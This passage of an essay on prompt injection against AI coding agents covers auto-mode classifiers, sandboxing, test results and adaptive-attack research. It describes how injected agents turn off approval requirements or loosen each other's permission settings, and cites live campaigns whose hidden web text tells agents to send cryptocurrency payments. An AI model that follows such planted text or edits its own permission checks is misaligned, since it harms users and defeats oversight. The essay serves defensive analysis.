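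In August 2026, after finding a way past Claude Code's automatic approval system, Rehberger concluded that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox. He advises developers to restrict the agent's network access, monitor it, and keep home directories, login keys and cloud credentials out of its reach. Willison agrees, and for agents that must have credentials, he recommends accounts separate from the live product, with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains less.

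Following that advice also limits what an agent can automate. An agent without credentials for the live product can write and test a change, but a person or another system has to release it. If the agent works unattended, the release may be the step its owner most wanted to automate.

### Agents that can change their own permissions

Restrictions on an agent are useless if the agent can remove them. Several of Rehberger's 2025 reports describe coding agents that were allowed to edit the ordinary settings files where their permissions were stored. In GitHub Copilot, an injection could turn off the requirement for user approval, after which the agent could run any command. Amp had a similar flaw that let an injection add commands and tools to the approved set.

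In each case, the developers had treated editing a file as harmless and running a command as dangerous, but an agent that could edit its settings file could give itself permission to run commands. The remedy is to store permissions where the agent can't write, or to require a person's approval for every change to them.

By September 2025, some vendors had stopped their agents from editing their own settings. Rehberger then pointed out that many developers run two agents on one computer, such as Copilot and Claude Code, and that each could edit the other's settings. An injected agent could loosen the second agent's restrictions, and the second could then loosen the first's. He called this "cross-agent privilege escalation".

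A vendor can fairly easily protect its settings file from its own agent, but it has much less control over what a competitor's agent does on the same machine. Separate sandboxes solve this problem if neither agent can write to the other's settings through a shared folder.

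## Making successful attacks rare, and whether that is enough

Sandboxes protect only the people who set them up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to do. Developers who don't want that work can have Claude Code ask before it runs a command or changes a file, or they can turn off these requests and work without either safeguard. The remaining approach to prompt injection is to let the agent keep its capabilities and make injections very unlikely to succeed.

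Besides training the model to ignore planted instructions, developers add classifiers, separate models that inspect what the agent reads or is about to do. If both worked well enough, Marta could keep an agent that reads strangers' mail, searches her files and sends replies by itself.

### A classifier in place of the approval button

The strongest published case for this approach is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals.

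When Claude fetches a web page or opens a file, a probe scans the text for attempts to hijack the model and adds a warning if it finds one. Before Claude acts, the classifier compares the action with what the user asked for and blocks it if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside address. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

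Anthropic's argument starts from how people treated the old permission prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they can evidently object when a question seems worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

To measure human review directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and let through only six that a tester had refused. Testers also got worse as a session went on, catching about 17% of the commands early and about 5%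 after fifty or more prompts.

The experiment measures attention, and its conditions probably favour the classifier. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and someone guarding a live database might read more carefully, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a competent attacker would try to make them look routine.

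Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on harder cases by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

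Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### None of 720

Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation of prompt injection from the company Trajectory Labs, which kept its 72 test scenarios hidden from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

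| Models tested | Attack success rate with automatic review | Attack success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The right-hand column shows that roughly one attempt in a thousand succeeded against the Claude models with no classifier at all, so nearly all of their resistance came from training. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the models resist attacks, but the zero is weak evidence for auto mode's classifier, which had almost nothing left to catch. In Codex, by contrast, automatic review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

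The comparison between companies has its own limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test excluded the safeguards built into each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

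In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He could not see how any version of auto mode would recognise a malicious software package that looked ordinary.

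### Rehberger's result and Anthropic's reply

Later that month, Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, succeeded in up to 80% of runs. He tried three versions five times each, and Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger did not offer the figures as a general success rate.

Anthropic closed his report as "Informative". According to Crosley, the company's position was that auto mode is a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is isolation from the operating system and control of network traffic. This is consistent with the August post, which states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

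It is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic's staff had said. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had told Willison in an interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have titled its August post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Rehberger complained of mixed messages. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product, which seems right.

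Both results can be true. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged on the newer models, whereas Rehberger designed his for the product he was attacking. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, came to agree with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an attacker's instructions. A test of prompt injection might therefore not have included anything like it, even though having their machine taken over harms the user just as much either way.

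An attacker can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, which the 720 failures do not rule out. Someone who makes 320 attempts then has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996³²⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

### Attackers who adapt

The standard evidence on this point is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. The researchers attacked twelve published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules.

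The automated methods all ran a loop in which a program proposed an attack, scored the response and used the score to improve the next attempt. Some trained an attacking model by trial and error, and others kept the most promising texts and had a model vary them. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, had let through 2% of attacks on a fixed test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections, let through 71%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

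Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, against classifiers, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider attacking Claude Code would not see that score. The researchers consider these conditions fair because a defence should hold against someone who knows how it works, which is the usual standard in computer security. They still think classifiers are worth having for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's main authors, also contributed to Anthropic's August post on auto mode, so the company was well placed to know the limits of testing against a fixed set of attacks.

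Tests published in 2026 support the same conclusion, though some of their numbers are smaller. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against a cheap attacker with few attempts. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on the model GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Some defences held up, especially those that restrict the system around the model. People who propose new defences have also started to test them against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives the attacker a description of the defence and up to 200 attempts per case, on the grounds that fixed tests "can substantially overestimate robustness".

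The most recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind. By autumn 2026, some Gemini and Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks people had devised in a public competition, so Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to its task. In one, the agent has just booked a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record someone's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

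The group used the company's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and eventually broke 99 of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 against Gemini 4 Argon itself. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each failed in 99.

These figures offer some support for training as a defence. Gemini 4 Argon was far harder to fool than its predecessors, and attackers running on weaker Gemini models broke no scenarios against it in 150 attempts. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they broke 13 scenarios. A model that withstands every attack in a test can therefore still fail against a better attacker, and the most resistant models may also be the most capable attackers.

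Kurakin and colleagues made defense harder in their test than it would be in ordinary use. They switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, and the unwanted actions were harmless, so a model could not reject them merely for looking dangerous. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, a weaker attacker with 25 attempts per scenario succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

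### Which comparison is fair

How much these results matter depends partly on who is attacking. If a criminal plants the same text on a thousand websites and waits for agents to read it, a defence that halves the success rate roughly halves the number of victims. Someone who wants one company's source code can study that company's agent and keep trying, so the worst case matters more to that company than the average. The two kinds of attacker overlap somewhat, because millions of people use the same few models. An attacker can use their own account to find a text that works, then use it against everyone else.

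Anthropic compares auto mode with a person who has been clicking "approve" all afternoon, and auto mode is clearly safer than that. Zvi reached much the same view in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, writing that auto mode is not entirely safe but that people had mostly been approving requests without thinking. Rehberger and Willison compare it with a sandbox, where an attacker who controls the agent still can't reach the user's passwords. Auto mode makes developers safer if they were never going to set up a sandbox, but less safe if they abandon one because of the zero result.

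Crosley recommends keeping auto mode and adding isolation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) follows similar reasoning, dividing risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. If successful attacks become ten times rarer but agents can do ten times the damage, the expected loss stays the same.

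Sandboxes deserve some of the same suspicion as classifiers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that designers of defences outside the model have also mostly tested them on fixed attacks, the practice that made the earlier defences look strong. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Crosley quotes, adds that an agent needs outside information to be useful, so every practical sandbox has to let some through, and something, often another model, has to judge what gets through.

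The last disagreement is about how much usefulness to give up. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who did not. Keen developers may have adopted it first, so the feature may not account for the whole difference. But even a much smaller gain would tempt most companies. They can measure the gain every week, but they can't see the harm from a rare attack until it happens.

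### Attacks outside the laboratory

In his essay on the normalization of deviance, Rehberger argues that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". An agent that has read ten thousand web pages without trouble may be well defended, or nobody may have attacked it.

One objection is that attackers have had years to exploit prompt injection and have gained little from it. When Willison, who agrees with Rehberger, shared the essay, he wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without headline-grabbing economic harm. He had also predicted that in 2026 coding agents would suffer their equivalent of the *Challenger* disaster.

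Reports from 2026 show that criminals have at least begun to try attacking AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used a fake documentation page whose hidden text told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. The other used a site posing as the cryptocurrency service DeBank, whose hidden text told agents to treat it as the real one. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. Two accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when they could compare it with the real site.

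In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. Crosley mentions a more damaging case, in which an attacker used a GitHub issue to get malware into the next release of Cline, a coding agent.

So the reply no longer holds for attempts, though it still largely holds for losses. The payments Zscaler recorded totalled $3 and came from its own test agent. OWASP's low count of prompt injection incidents also suggests that losses are low, apart from silent leaks. Losses may be low because defences are good, or equally because few agents could spend money or publish software until recently. If the second explanation is right, the record so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

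### Who calls the problem unsolved

People who build models, as well as people who attack them, now say that prompt injection remains unsolved. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, conclude that it is "quite far from solved" and that training models to resist it should perhaps not be the only defence. In a post on defending browser agents, Anthropic describes it as "an active area of research". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that companies building agents now say plainly that they are unlikely to solve it fully within the model.

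*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. He gives the same reason as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. He doesn't think limits on agents fully solve the problem. Allow-lists have sometimes helped attackers by approving in advance the commands they needed, and he said researchers had shown attacks that work with only two parts of the lethal trifecta. He wants monitoring that can stop an agent as fast as the agent can act.

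Only some sources show Rehberger's part in spreading this view. OWASP and OpenAI have cited him. Kurakin and colleagues cite Greshake and OWASP but not Rehberger. Fogel, according to Poireault's report of his talk, credited Willison and Meta.

Others reached the same conclusion independently of Rehberger. Willison had reached it by September 2022, months before Rehberger's first posts on LLM applications. Nasr and colleagues drew on older research on images altered to fool image-recognition software, where for a decade researchers had published defences that adaptive attacks then broke.
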